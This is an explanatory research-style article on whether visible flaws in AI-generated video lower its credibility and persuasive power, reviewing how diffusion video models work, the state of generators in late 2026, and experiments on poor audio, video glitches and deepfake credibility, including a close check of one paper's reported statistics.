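# Do visible flaws make AI-generated video less believable, and what does that mean for measuring its power to persuade?

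## What are generation artifacts, and why do they matter for judging risk?

AI video generators turn a written prompt or a still image into a short clip, and the newer ones also add speech and other sounds. Sometimes the clip contains flaws that no camera could have recorded, such as a hand with six fingers, a shop sign in no known alphabet, or a voice that runs ahead of the lips. These flaws are called generation artifacts, and they can affect how people judge the risk of disinformation. If a generator's fakes look flawed, it seems to follow that viewers will distrust them, and therefore that the generator adds little to what a propagandist could already do.

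Google made a similar inference from visible flaws to low risk in *Veo*, its technical report on the Veo 3 video generator. It listed small hallucinations that "mark videos as clearly fake" among its reasons for seeing little evidence of dangerous capabilities. The tests behind that assessment covered self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity rather than propaganda.

It looks like one step and is really three:

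1. **Flaws cause distrust.** Viewers register the artifact, consciously or not, and find the video less believable.
2. **Distrust weakens persuasion.** Viewers who find a video less believable change their minds less.
3. **A weak effect in a test means a low risk in the world.** If a generator's clips barely move people in an experiment, they will barely move people when somebody with a purpose posts them.

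Any of these could fail on its own. People half-watching on a phone may never notice a sixth finger, or they may notice it and be persuaded anyway. The clips in the test may also be worse than those a patient forger would release, since a forger can discard the failures. So even a good study that finds flaws lower trust has tested only the start of the chain.

### How a diffusion model makes a video

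Most generators today are diffusion models, and Google calls diffusion the de facto standard for generating images, sound and video. Engineers train a network to remove noise from clips, then have it generate a new clip by starting from pure noise.

Veo 3 uses latent diffusion, which adds a compression step. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames per second contain about 500 million pixels, far too many to process easily. So one network, the encoder, compresses the clip into a much smaller array of numbers (the "latent"), and another, the decoder, can turn that array back into a clip. The diffusion model is trained on the latents.

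In the textbook form of the training, a computer takes the latent *z* of a real clip and mixes in random noise *ε*:

*z*ₜ = *a*ₜ·*z* + *b*ₜ·*ε*

The mixture is nearly all clip when *t* is low and nearly all noise when *t* is high. The denoising network takes the mixture and a caption as input and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise, averaged over many clips and noise levels. To generate a new clip, the software starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a clean latent remains for the decoder to convert into video. Veo 3 does this for picture and sound jointly.

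The network learns which patterns tend to occur together, without explicit rules for anatomy, spelling or gravity. Its training score is an average over the whole latent (the compressed representation of the video), so an error in one finger barely changes it. A clip can therefore look excellent overall but still contain an absurd error in one small area.

### Where the flaws turn up

Hands are probably hard because they are small, have many joints and are often partly hidden behind cups, phones or other hands. A model that has learned that fingers appear next to other fingers can easily add an extra one. Writing is even harder, because an error small enough to leave a face recognizable can make a letter illegible. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison of four leading models from November 2026, includes gibberish on shop signs among the complaints it reports from working creators.

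The creators also complain that noodles twirl around the chopsticks in a way that looks fake at a glance. The physics is wrong because the model reproduces the look of motion without computing any forces. DoNews adds that blows in fight scenes seem to have no weight for the same reason. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) found that the generators could make lifelike footage from a simple prompt but still struggled with realistic dancing.

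Continuity fails when something that should stay the same changes, such as the lead actor's face from one shot to the next. A common cause is that people generate shots separately and join them afterwards, with nothing to keep the face the same. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generates several shots and the cuts between them in a single pass, which, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, helps keep characters and scenes consistent.

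Talking faces combine most of these difficulties. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, trace the flaws of synthetic faces to the number of things a model must estimate at once: the face's geometry, movement, lighting and skin texture, and the timing of the mouth against the voice. An error in any of these can leave a trace, such as shading that does not fit the room or a visible seam where synthetic face meets real neck. People who test generators pay special attention to lip movement. *VABench* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate audio and video together, has separate scores for audio-video synchronization and for the match between lips and speech, which suggests that developers cannot yet assume a model will get either right.

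### Flaws that have nothing to do with AI

Real recordings can look or sound bad too. A video call freezes, a cheap microphone adds a hiss, or a clip loses detail as it passes through several messaging apps. This loss of quality is transmission degradation. It differs from a generation artifact, such as a sixth finger, because no generative model causes it.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of flaw are evidence of different things. A sixth finger is good evidence that the event never happened, while a frozen frame is good evidence of a poor internet connection. If viewers trust both videos less, they cannot be reasoning only about fakery. One possible explanation is processing fluency, or how easy something feels to take in. People tend to trust what feels easy, and either kind of flaw can make a video harder to take in. Another is uncanniness, the eerie feeling produced by a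 face or voice that is almost natural, which a synthetic smile might cause but a frozen frame seldom would.

In their experiments, Wegmann and colleagues distinguish between recorded videos, distorted videos and deepfakes. The distorted videos are real footage that the researchers degraded without a generative model, by laying a faint duplicate over the picture, adding an echo to the speech, or delaying the soundtrack by one second. A deepfake is video or audio in which AI has synthesized a person's face, voice or both.

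Viewers can't always tell which category a flaw belongs to, because the categories are based on where the flaw came from and viewers see only the flaw itself. The delayed soundtrack is an example. Speech out of sync with the lips is a classic sign of a synthetic face, but it also occurs in badly encoded television broadcasts.

### Four things that "less believable" can mean

People who discuss fake videos slide easily between believing a video, spotting a fake and changing one's mind. Experimenters measure these separately.

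*Message credibility* is how accurate, authentic and believable viewers judge a message to be. Following an established scale, Wegmann and colleagues ask viewers to rate the message from 1 to 7 on each adjective, then average the three ratings.

*Detection* is a viewer's judgment that somebody altered or generated the video. The same researchers ask, "Do you think the video has been digitally altered?" and accept "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The word is slightly misleading because it also covers wrong judgments, such as when a viewer calls genuine footage fake.

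*Persuasion* is a change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that a message causes, measured against people who did not see it.

*Persuasive uplift* is the extra persuasion that someone achieves with a video generator, compared with the best means available without it.

Suppose someone generates a 15-second clip of a mayor taking an envelope of cash in a car park. The number plate behind her is gibberish, and her thumb merges with the envelope. One viewer notices the thumb at once, says the video has been altered, and rates its credibility at 2 out of 7. A week later, a pollster asks him how honest the mayor is, and he rates her lower than he would have without seeing the clip. It persuaded him even though he detected the fake and disbelieved it, perhaps because he half-remembers something about cash, or because he thinks nobody would bother to invent such a thing about an honest politician.

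His neighbour misses every flaw and gives the clip a high credibility rating of 6. But the clip doesn't persuade her. She already thought the mayor was a crook, so her opinion doesn't change.

Uplift needs one more comparison. Imagine that a researcher shows the clip to a random half of a large group and then asks everyone to rate the mayor's honesty from 0 to 10. Those who saw nothing give her 6.0 on average and those who saw the clip give her 5.4, so the clip's persuasive effect is 0.6 points. Now a further random group reads the same accusation as a plain text post and gives her 5.5, an effect of 0.5. If text is the best alternative, then:

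uplift = effect of the generated video − effect of the best alternative = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real cases. The clip clearly persuades people, but the generator adds almost nothing to its effect, because a written lie would have persuaded them nearly as well.

The risk judgment depends on the alternative, or comparator, that AI-generated video is measured against. The comparator could be text, as above, or a fake made with older tools. It could be a *cheapfake*, a video altered with simple editing rather than AI, for instance by slowing a speech down until the speaker sounds drunk. It could also be a *decontextualized video*, real footage with a false account of what it shows, such as last year's riot presented as this morning's. A decontextualized video has no generation artifacts, so AI-generated video with visible flaws, such as deformed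 thumbs, may have trouble matching its believability.

### Video generators in late 2026

The flaws change as video models improve. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* of September 2025 lists more accurate physics and synchronized audio among the capabilities that had been difficult for earlier models. Fourteen months later, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes native audio, which the model generates along with the picture, as a baseline expectation and puts standard clips at 15 to 30 seconds. Google's newest generator fits that description, at the lower end of the range for length. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced on 5 November that the model creates and edits 15-second clips natively and with stronger consistency. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported the same day that these clips are 50% longer than before and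 that Google also promises more natural speech.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May for the first model in that line, acknowledges that complete consistency through a series of edits, scenes with complex motion and perfectly accurate text remain challenges. Creators were still giving DoNews a similar list in November. The model can also change what people say in an existing video, but Google DeepMind is withholding that ability while it works out how to release it safely. So when a public product cannot change what a real person says, the reason may be the company's decision, and another company may decide differently.

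OpenAI has stopped offering AI video generation, at least for now. Sora became unavailable on 26 April 2026, according to the notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and has not returned. The shutdown came barely a month after OpenAI set out the product's protections in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* first reported a possible return, and 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) relayed the details. OpenAI was negotiating with a startup whose founders include the former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. The startup would adapt the model into a professional tool for film-makers. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and neither had commented in public.

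Many video generators remain available without Sora. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranks 23 models on turning a still image into a video with sound, which is also the natural way to make a deepfake of a real person. Evaluators compare two clips made from the same image, without knowing which model made each, and choose the one they prefer. The company converts these votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. MiniMax H3 leads with 1140 points, but the margins of error of the top seven models overlap, so there is no clear winner. Veo 3.1, a successor to the model that Google judged prone to hallucinations that give its videos away, ranks 13th with 1028. By the usual Elo formula, this 112-point gap means that evaluators would prefer MiniMax H3's clip to Veo 3.1's about two times in three.

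MiniMax H3 also tops Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a ranking of models whose weights anyone can download and run without using the developer's service. A restriction like the one Google DeepMind placed on speech editing therefore wouldn't work on one of the best video generators.

These rankings are good evidence that generators have improved, but weaker evidence of how well their videos deceive people. Evaluators choose the clip they prefer, without saying whether they would have taken it for real. A dull, shaky clip of a car park could lose to a polished tracking shot and still fool more viewers.

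## Does poor picture or sound make people trust a real recording less?

An AI-generated video that shows a hand with six fingers looks both badly made and fake, so viewers could distrust it for either reason. Researchers can separate the two by degrading only the picture or sound of a real recording, without changing the words, and giving some people the clean version and others the degraded one. If people trust the degraded version less, its technical quality must be the reason, because both versions are real.

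Over the past decade, psychologists have repeatedly tested whether poor picture or sound makes people trust a speaker less, mostly out of concern for job applicants, witnesses and patients. It usually does, but the effect is modest, and in one recent replication it was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments are an imperfect guide to disinformation because participants nearly always rate a person, whereas many fake videos are meant to convince people that an event took place.

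### Bad sound

The simplest experiments come from Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*. They cut two conference talks from YouTube, one on engineering and one on physics, to two or three minutes, and showed 97 people one talk with good sound and the other with bad. According to USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), an announcement from Schwarz's university, viewers who struggled to hear a talk thought the talk was worse, the speaker less intelligent and likeable, and the research less important. In a second experiment, 99 people heard two radio interviews with scientists, and again the scientists lost credibility when the sound was poor. Listeners also heard the scientists' credentials, but this made no difference, according to Lab Manager's *What Makes Someone Believe or Reject Science?*.

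Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021), in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, tested whether poor sound also makes witnesses less credible. In their first experiment, 195 people listened to two boys, aged 10 and 11, describe a trip to the cinema and a visit to the doctor. One recording had an echo, like that of a large room, and the researchers had used software to clean up the other. Listeners rated how credible, reliable and trustworthy each boy was, from 1 to 5. The clean recording averaged 4.07 and the echoing one 3.72. Some participants heard the echo on the cinema story and others on the doctor story, so differences between the stories can't explain the gap.

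The echo was strong. On another 5-point scale, listeners rated the clean recording 4.07 for how easy it was to understand and the echoing one 2.01. So a drop of about two points in ease of understanding came with a drop of about a third of a point in trust.

Bild and colleagues report this loss of trust as *d* = 0.32. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary, which makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales. If *d* is 0.35, a randomly chosen rating of the clear recording will beat a randomly chosen rating of the poor one about 60% of the time, where pure chance would give 50%. (The averages and standard deviations in the paper actually work out nearer 0.4 than 0.32. Either way the effect is real but not large.)

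The second experiment used the same recordings to test memory. Listeners saw 20 statements and judged which matched the testimony. After clear audio, they recognized 72% of the accurate statements and wrongly accepted 32% of the inaccurate ones. After audio with an echo, they recognized 66% and wrongly accepted 38%. Nearly all of this decline occurred when the recording with the echo came first, before listeners knew there would be a test. Bild and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to a witness they find less credible. If so, a flaw could make a message harder to remember as well as less believable.

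The third experiment tested how people used the evidence. Participants read a trial summary of more than 2,000 words about a parent whose car had hit a child outside a school, then rated the driver's guilt from 0 to 100. Next they heard two witnesses, one for each side, disagree about how far away the car was when the child ran out. One witness's audio was clear and the other's echoed. Participants rated the clear witness 3.60 out of 5 and the echoing one 3.18 (*d* = 0.55). They also moved their guilt ratings towards the side with the clear witness, although most of this movement happened when the clear witness was for the defence.

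The result on guilt is more interesting than the ratings of the witnesses, because a change of verdict is closer to persuasion, but it is also weaker. Only 118 of the 205 participants could correctly state the distance each witness had given, and Bild and colleagues dropped the rest. They had a good reason, since they wanted to show that the echo mattered even to people who had taken in the facts. But the echo may have affected who got the distances wrong, so dropping those people could bias the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The ratings of the witnesses don't have this problem, since the pattern was the same in the full sample.

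Each participant in these studies heard one good recording and one bad one, so the contrast was hard to miss. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, avoided this by playing each listener a single clip. Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* traces the idea to a faculty meeting on Zoom, where Scholl found himself siding with a colleague he usually disagreed with. That colleague was calling from a professional-grade home studio, while Scholl's usual ally was using an old laptop's microphone.

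More than 5,100 participants heard a job applicant, a would-be romantic partner or somebody describing a car accident, in a clear or tinny voice that was either human or obviously computer-generated. The researchers had some listeners transcribe the clip to check that they could make out the words. Listeners still judged speakers with tinny voices less hirable, datable, credible and intelligent. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that real applicants don't usually read out their applications, and that real hiring involves higher stakes and more factors to weigh.

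Barnstone (2025) then repeated the hiring experiments in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, using the original recordings and 248 new people. The original effect on hiring was *d* = 0.35 for a human voice and 0.43 for a computer voice, but Barnstone's was only 0.14. On a 100-point scale, the clear voice averaged 68 and the tinny one 67, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

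This is weak evidence against the original finding. After exclusions, Barnstone had 217 people, compared with 1,800 in the two original experiments, and the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect of 0.35. Barnstone also suggests that people may have grown used to bad microphones since the pandemic. If so, they could also grow used to the flaws in AI-generated video, which would then be less likely to put them on their guard.

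### Bad picture

There is less evidence on picture quality, partly because researchers often degrade picture and sound together. Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018), in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, filmed four actors playing candidates for a legal secretary job. They edited the videos to resemble bad Skype calls, with a filter that distorted the light, occasional frozen frames and background static. The sound never paused, so viewers could hear every word.

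On a scale from 1 to 10, the candidates averaged 6.91 for hirability in the clean videos and 6.31 in the degraded ones. A second experiment began by warning participants that picture and sound quality can sway people's judgment and asking them not to let this happen. These instructions made no difference. Across both experiments, with 193 participants in total, the effect was *d* = 0.44. Among participants who gave their top rating only to candidates in one kind of video, 64% gave it to candidates in clean videos. The difference in likeability was too small to be sure of.

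Poor video may also make people trust its publisher less. *News Video Quality Affects Online Sites' Credibility* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that low-quality videos on a newspaper's website led a young audience to find the newspaper less credible. NewsLab reports that the sample was 212 college-age news consumers, who also enjoyed the poor videos less. This loss of trust matters less to a propagandist, who can post one clip from an anonymous account and disappear, than to a newspaper that needs readers to keep trusting it.

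Michalovich and Hershkovitz (2020), in *Assessing YouTube science news' credibility*, made 12 versions of one science news video, varying its source, quality and popularity, and randomly assigned each of 707 people to watch one. Viewers who perceived the video as higher quality also tended to find it more credible. This is weaker evidence than a difference in credibility between the versions would be, because people who already believe a video may rate its production more favorably. Rough amateur footage also has its own appeal, so polish isn't always an advantage.

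### Glitches of less than a second

Melanie Brucks, Jacqueline Rifkin and Jeff Johnson published ten studies of video calls in *Nature* in December 2025. Johnson had begun by interviewing businesspeople about their virtual sales pitches, and they insisted that brief glitches didn't matter (Michigan Public, 2025).

Brucks and colleagues tested this with recordings made to look like video calls. Brucks told WQCS (2025) that they placed freezes in the pauses between words. The freezes lasted less than a second and no information was lost, according to Columbia Business School. This makes the test cleaner than Bild's, because an echo makes speech harder to follow even when listeners can work out every word.

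The glitches still made people judge the speakers less favourably. In one experiment, 497 people received health advice in a simulated online consultation. Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) reports that 77% felt confident about working with the health professional after a smooth call, compared with 61% after a glitchy one. In another experiment, more than 3,000 people watched job interviews, and glitches made them less likely to recommend the candidate. Glitches had a similar effect on how people judged financial advisers.

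The researchers also sorted glitches into ten common types and asked people how uncanny each one felt. Very short freezes were among the most uncanny, more so than freezes of several seconds. The more uncanny a type of glitch felt, the more it hurt a candidate's chances of being hired. Uncanniness predicted this harm better than how disruptive the glitch seemed or whether it affected sound or picture, although losing sound hurt candidates further because people missed words.

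When viewers saw a shared screen or slide deck instead of a face, the glitches didn't feel uncanny and didn't harm their judgments.

Two of the ten studies used records of real calls, where nobody controlled who got the glitches. In one, which covered 1,645 recorded conversations, people who experienced glitches liked their partners less and felt less heard. For the other, researchers searched the transcripts of 472 online parole hearings for words that people use when a call goes wrong. Prisoners got parole in 60% of the hearings without a reported problem and 48% of those with one.

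This 12-point gap is a correlation, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 16-point gap from the health experiment. Still, the researchers have a good argument that the glitches were close to random. Everyone used the same institutional internet, so richer prisoners couldn't have had better connections.

The parole figures could have other explanations. A transcript records a glitch only if somebody mentions it, and a longer hearing leaves more time for glitches to happen and be mentioned. If difficult cases take longer and also end in refusal more often, glitches and refusals would be correlated without either causing the other. Real glitches can also cut out part of an answer, which the glitches in the experiments were designed not to do. The parole figures make it more plausible that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but they can't show how large it is there.

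### Fluency or uncanniness?

Researchers who study bad sound usually explain their results by processing fluency, or how easy a message is to follow. People notice the difficulty but often misjudge its cause. Bild and colleagues point out that the feeling is often a fair guide, because muddled arguments and claims that clash with what a person knows really are harder to follow. People go wrong when they blame the content for a problem caused by the microphone. They are also less inclined to believe a printed statement in a low-contrast font. Schwarz told USC, "Anything that makes you stumble, makes the information seem less true." The tendency seems to start early, since *The medium helps the message* reports that the clarity of the sound affects which statements children endorse.

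Brucks and colleagues instead favour uncanniness as the explanation. A video call gives people the illusion of sitting opposite each other, and the illusion breaks when a face freezes or jerks. This causes a feeling that researchers measure with words such as "eerie", "creepy" and "strange". The feeling's origins are unclear, but *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* describes several evolutionary proposals, including that it helps people detect and avoid threats.

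Both explanations predict that flaws reduce trust. They differ on which flaws do so, and when.

| Case | Prediction from fluency | Prediction from uncanniness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeze of under a second, in a pause between words | Little harm, since the words are no harder to hear | Harm | Harm, according to Columbia Business School |
| A glitch while slides fill the screen | Some harm, if it makes the call harder to follow | No harm | No harm, according to Columbia Business School |
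| Tinny sound on an obviously artificial voice | Harm | Little harm, since nobody takes it for a person | Harm in Walter-Terrill and colleagues, no clear effect in Barnstone |
| Poor quality that viewers have been warned about | Less harm, since they know where the difficulty comes from | Harm, since an eerie feeling can survive a warning | Harm in Fiechter and colleagues |

The slides seem to be the best evidence for uncanniness, but fluency could also explain the result, because a half-second freeze is nearly invisible on a still slide and makes it no harder to read. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to put the same glitches into moving footage with no people in it.

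Fiechter and colleagues suggest another explanation for the result of the warning experiment. Viewers may have ignored the warning because they thought a bad connection was a sign of something about the candidate, such as a failure to test the equipment beforehand. The effect would then come from a somewhat reasonable inference about character, rather than from fluency or uncanniness.

The results for artificial voices are hard to explain by uncanniness, because listeners who know that a computer is speaking have no sense of human contact for poor sound to disrupt. Fluency explains these results easily. Both mechanisms probably exist, with fluency mattering more when speech is hard to hear and uncanniness mattering more when a face looks or moves unnaturally.

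Many flaws in AI-generated video don't make it harder to follow. A viewer can understand a speech even if the speaker has six fingers and the sign behind her is gibberish. If only fluency mattered, flaws like these would make a fake only slightly less believable, while muffled or badly timed speech would do more damage. (Fluency has not explained results with deepfakes well.) If uncanniness matters more, a slight error around the mouth could reduce belief more than a large one in the background.

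Uncanniness could also make each remaining error seem worse as generators improve and make fewer of them. According to *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, people accept a narrower range of distortion in a face as it becomes more realistic. Discussing AI with Columbia Business School, Brucks similarly said she thinks increasingly realistic calls could feel even more uncanny when something goes wrong.

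Fluency may also work differently when people care about the answer, as they usually do in politics. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that ease improves people's evaluation when it supports a belief they welcome and lowers their evaluation when it supports one they don't. Suppose a crisp video shows a mayor taking a bribe. Its clarity may make her opponents like it more and her supporters find it more unpleasant. Few people have such feelings about an applicant for a legal secretary job, so the hiring experiments may be a poor guide to how partisans respond.

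### Why a fire or a crowd may be different

Nearly all these studies involve a person talking, but disinformation often doesn't. It may instead show a burning warehouse, a flooded street or a crowd storming a parliament, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results apply to such footage.

People are unusually good at noticing when a face is wrong. *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions* attributes this to a specialized ability to perceive an upright face as a single arrangement of features, which can make even a subtle error stand out. Turning the face upside down disrupts this ability. *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* reports that, in a test with famous faces and cartoon characters, the effect of a distortion depended on how realistic the face was and whether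 it was upright.

Flames have no standard arrangement, and few viewers have watched a warehouse burn, so most people don't know exactly what to expect and may not find it odd when a flame vanishes between frames. A crowd falls somewhere in between. It contains hundreds of faces, but each may be only a few pixels wide, too small for anyone to notice a misplaced eye. Two protesters could merge into one at the edge of the picture without looking eerie, because nobody was looking there.

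However, specialization may extend beyond faces. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* states in its subtitle that expertise makes examples that deviate from the norm more uncanny. By that reasoning, a firefighter might find generated flames unsettling even if her neighbours saw nothing odd. *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions* (2026) goes further, applying uncanniness to anything that looks highly realistic but not fully natural, whether or not it has a face. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that glitches on shared screens did no harm, although slides may be too static to be a fair test, as they may be for fluency.

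The judgment is also different. Someone who finds a doctor on a video call slightly creepy can decide not to work with that doctor. Someone watching a clip of a fire has no speaker to dislike and has to decide whether the fire happened. Poor quality might even seem appropriate, since people who film emergencies are often running, far away or surrounded by smoke. If viewers blame the smoke for a blurred picture, the blur gives them no reason to doubt that the fire happened.

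## Do the flaws of synthetic video lower its credibility?

The flaws of synthetic video can be evidence that nobody said the words in it, unlike flaws such as a frozen frame or poor sound from a bad microphone. In the most careful experiments so far, viewers of a crude deepfake rated it about half a standard deviation less credible than other viewers rated the real video, but on average they still found it quite believable.

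That result comes from Wegmann and colleagues, who ran three preregistered experiments with 333, 355 and 365 people. Preregistering means recording the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. All three experiments used footage of the same talk, first with ordinary distortions and then with a synthetic face and voice.

### One talk, seven damaged versions

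An actor gave an educational talk straight to camera. The researchers chose an unknown actor and avoided politics so that fame and party loyalty would not affect the ratings. Each participant watched one version online, could not pause or skip it, and then rated its credibility. The participants were English speakers in the United States who take online surveys for money, so they were probably more used to the internet than most people.

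Study I compared the clean video with one that had ghosting (the faint duplicate laid over the picture). Study II used the whole talk, which lasts nearly seven and a half minutes, and made the ghosting weaker. It added a version with a mild echo on the speech and another with the soundtrack one second late. Wegmann and colleagues picked ghosting and echo partly because neither looks like an attempt to deceive.

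Study III tested a synthetic face and a synthetic voice, both made with AI. For the face, the researchers used Latent Image Animator, a program that makes a portrait photograph copy the movements of a face in a video. It works at only 256 by 256 pixels, so they pasted the animated portrait over the presenter's face in 1280 by 720 footage. For the voice, they trained a model on 14 minutes of recorded test sentences and used it to convert the original narration into the new voice. One group saw the synthetic face with the real voice, another saw the real face with the synthetic voice, a third got both the synthetic face and voice, and a fourth watched the unaltered video. The researchers made these fakes in 2023, and generators have improved a great deal since.

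| Study | Version | Credibility compared with the untouched video | Viewers who said it was altered (untouched video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Strong ghosting | Lower: 5.8 against 6.2 | 74% (14%) |
| II | Weaker ghosting | No significant difference | 63% (10%) |
| II | Mild echo | No significant difference | 23% (10%) |
| II | Sound one second late | No significant difference | 41% (10%) |
| III | Synthetic face | No significant difference | 42% (14%) |
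| III | Synthetic voice | No significant difference | 32% (14%) |
| III | Synthetic face and voice | Lower: 5.64 against 6.18 | 54% (14%) |

### How much credibility the deepfake lost

In Study III, only the combination of synthetic face and synthetic voice lowered credibility significantly, from 6.18 to 5.64 on the seven-point scale. The standard deviations were 0.99 and 1.17, or about 1.08 when combined, which gives:

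*d* = (6.18 − 5.64) / 1.08 = 0.5

That is close to the 0.44 that Fiechter and colleagues found when they made job interviews look like bad Skype calls. Replacing somebody's face and voice did about as much harm as a poor connection, though the comparison is rough because the two studies addressed different questions.

The fake's score of 5.64 is also far above the scale's midpoint of 4. But an uncontroversial lesson from a stranger gives people little reason to object, so both versions were easier to believe than a video of a politician taking a bribe would be. The experiment therefore shows how much credibility a flawed fake loses when its message is easy to accept, but not how much it would lose if viewers already wanted to reject it.

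It's also uncertain whether the flaws caused the loss. The researchers compared a flawed deepfake with a real recording, and the two differed in other ways. For example, the deepfake had a different voice, and some people may have preferred the original. To isolate the flaws, the researchers would have needed a second deepfake with the same face and voice but no visible or audible errors, which would have been very hard to make in 2023. Each condition also used only one video, so a quirk of either video could account for part of the difference.

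Participants in Studies II and III learned from the talk, and the amount they learned did not differ significantly between versions. They took a test of 16 multiple-choice questions before and after the talk, half on facts and half on concepts. The soundtrack contained all the information needed for the test, so a warped face was unlikely to interfere with learning. People who watched the full fake learned about as much as the others, but found it less credible.

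Wegmann and colleagues measured processing fluency by asking people to rate how easy the video was to watch, on a slider from "difficult" to "easy". Ratings for the full deepfake and the real video were so similar that the researchers concluded there was no meaningful difference. This counts against the fluency explanation, which predicts that the deepfake should have felt harder to watch.

The slider measured ease only crudely, since most people pushed it all the way to one end or the other. It could still detect a large loss of ease, as in Study I, where strong ghosting lowered the average from 86.7 to 57.2 out of 100, but it may have missed a small one.

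The deepfake made the presenter seem significantly less vivid, both with the synthetic face alone and with the synthetic face and voice together. In Study II, ghosting and late sound each reduced vividness, but neither significantly lowered credibility. Viewers apparently notice that a person seems less present well before they find the message less believable.

### Checking the paper's summary against its tables

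Some of the conclusions that Wegmann and colleagues draw are stronger than their numbers, and one pair of numbers looks wrong.

In Study I, the paper gives an odd pair of effect sizes for ghosting, 0.50 for credibility and 0.18 for fluency. Both are rank-biserial correlations, which compare every viewer of the clean video with every viewer of the distorted one. The correlation is the share of these pairs in which the clean video got the higher rating, minus the share in which the distorted video did. A result of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that the clean video got the higher rating in every pair. Ghosting would therefore seem to have hurt belief much more than ease of viewing.

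The averages show the opposite:

| Measure | Clean | Ghosting | *d* from the averages | Rank-biserial to expect from that *d* | Rank-biserial printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.37 | about 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Fluency (0 to 100) | 86.7 | 57.2 | 1.07 | about 0.55 | 0.18 |

The expected values are only a guide, because they assume that ratings follow a bell curve, and these didn't quite. The two printed effect sizes were almost certainly swapped. The paper's appendix agrees with the averages, giving a *d* of 0.38 for credibility and 1.06 for fluency. The *p*-values seem to have been swapped too. With groups of 162 and 171 people, a rank-biserial of 0.18 should produce a *p*-value of about 0.004, which matches the one the paper prints next to it, under fluency.

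With them put back, ghosting still lowered credibility by more than chance would explain, but the effect was modest, at less than half the printed 0.50.

In Study II, videos with ghosting or late sound did not differ significantly in credibility from the untouched video. After correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-values in the appendix are 0.68 for ghosting and 0.31 for late sound, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet Wegmann and colleagues write in their overview of the three studies that Study II shows visual and timing cues "systematically affect credibility", and they list its ghosting in their conclusion among the distortions that reduced belief.

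The significant differences were between damaged videos: the echo version scored 6.22, against 5.87 for ghosting and 5.81 for late sound. Even these differences were not significant when the researchers repeated the analysis with standard tests based on averages. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly state that ghosting and late sound reduced credibility compared with the echo but not compared with the baseline.

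It is quite possible that ghosting and late sound cause a small loss of credibility that Study II did not detect. Each group had only about 89 people, and the correction for six comparisons made the test strict, so the study would miss an effect as large as the one in Study I about half the time.

The echo did no detectable harm, unlike the bad sound in earlier studies, probably because it was mild. The echo that made witnesses less trustworthy also made them much harder to understand, but this one had no significant effect on how easy people found the video to understand.

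The third discrepancy matters most for judging AI video. In the same overview, Wegmann and colleagues say that the deepfake's visual artifacts lowered credibility more than the synthetic voice did. In their appendix, the voice appears, if anything, to have lowered it more. In comparisons with the untouched video, the corrected *p*-value was 0.058 for the synthetic voice alone and 0.27 for the synthetic face alone. A separate Bayesian analysis estimated that the voice lowered credibility by 0.46 points, with a 99.8% probability that it lowered credibility at all. The three deepfakes didn't differ significantly from one another.

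The claim about visual artifacts does fit the results for vividness, which the fake face lowered and the fake voice did not. For credibility, the safest reading is that the full fake scored about half a point lower, and that the face and the voice may each have lowered the score on their own. The data don't show which mattered more, so a developer couldn't use them to argue that a generator is harmless because its faces no longer have flaws, or because it produces no sound.

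### Does suspicion cause distrust?

Participants also said whether they thought the video had been digitally altered. Of those who watched the full deepfake, 54% said yes, 28% didn't know and 18% said no. Of those who watched the real video, 14% said yes.

In every study, people who suspected that the video had been altered rated it less credible. The correlation between suspicion and credibility was −0.25 in Study I, −0.27 in Study II and −0.40 in Study III. These correlations don't establish that viewers spotted the fake and then stopped believing it, though Wegmann and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that perceived alteration "reduced credibility" whether or not a manipulation was present.

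But they randomly assigned which video each person watched, not who became suspicious. Viewers became suspicious or didn't for their own reasons, so the correlation of −0.40 has several other possible explanations.

Viewers may disbelieve the presenter before they suspect that the video was altered. They give a low rating because they find the presenter unconvincing, and when they are then asked about digital alteration, it seems to explain their reaction. Or some people may distrust most of what they see online, and would give low ratings and answer yes whatever the researchers showed them. A few of the 14% who thought the real video was altered may well be such people.

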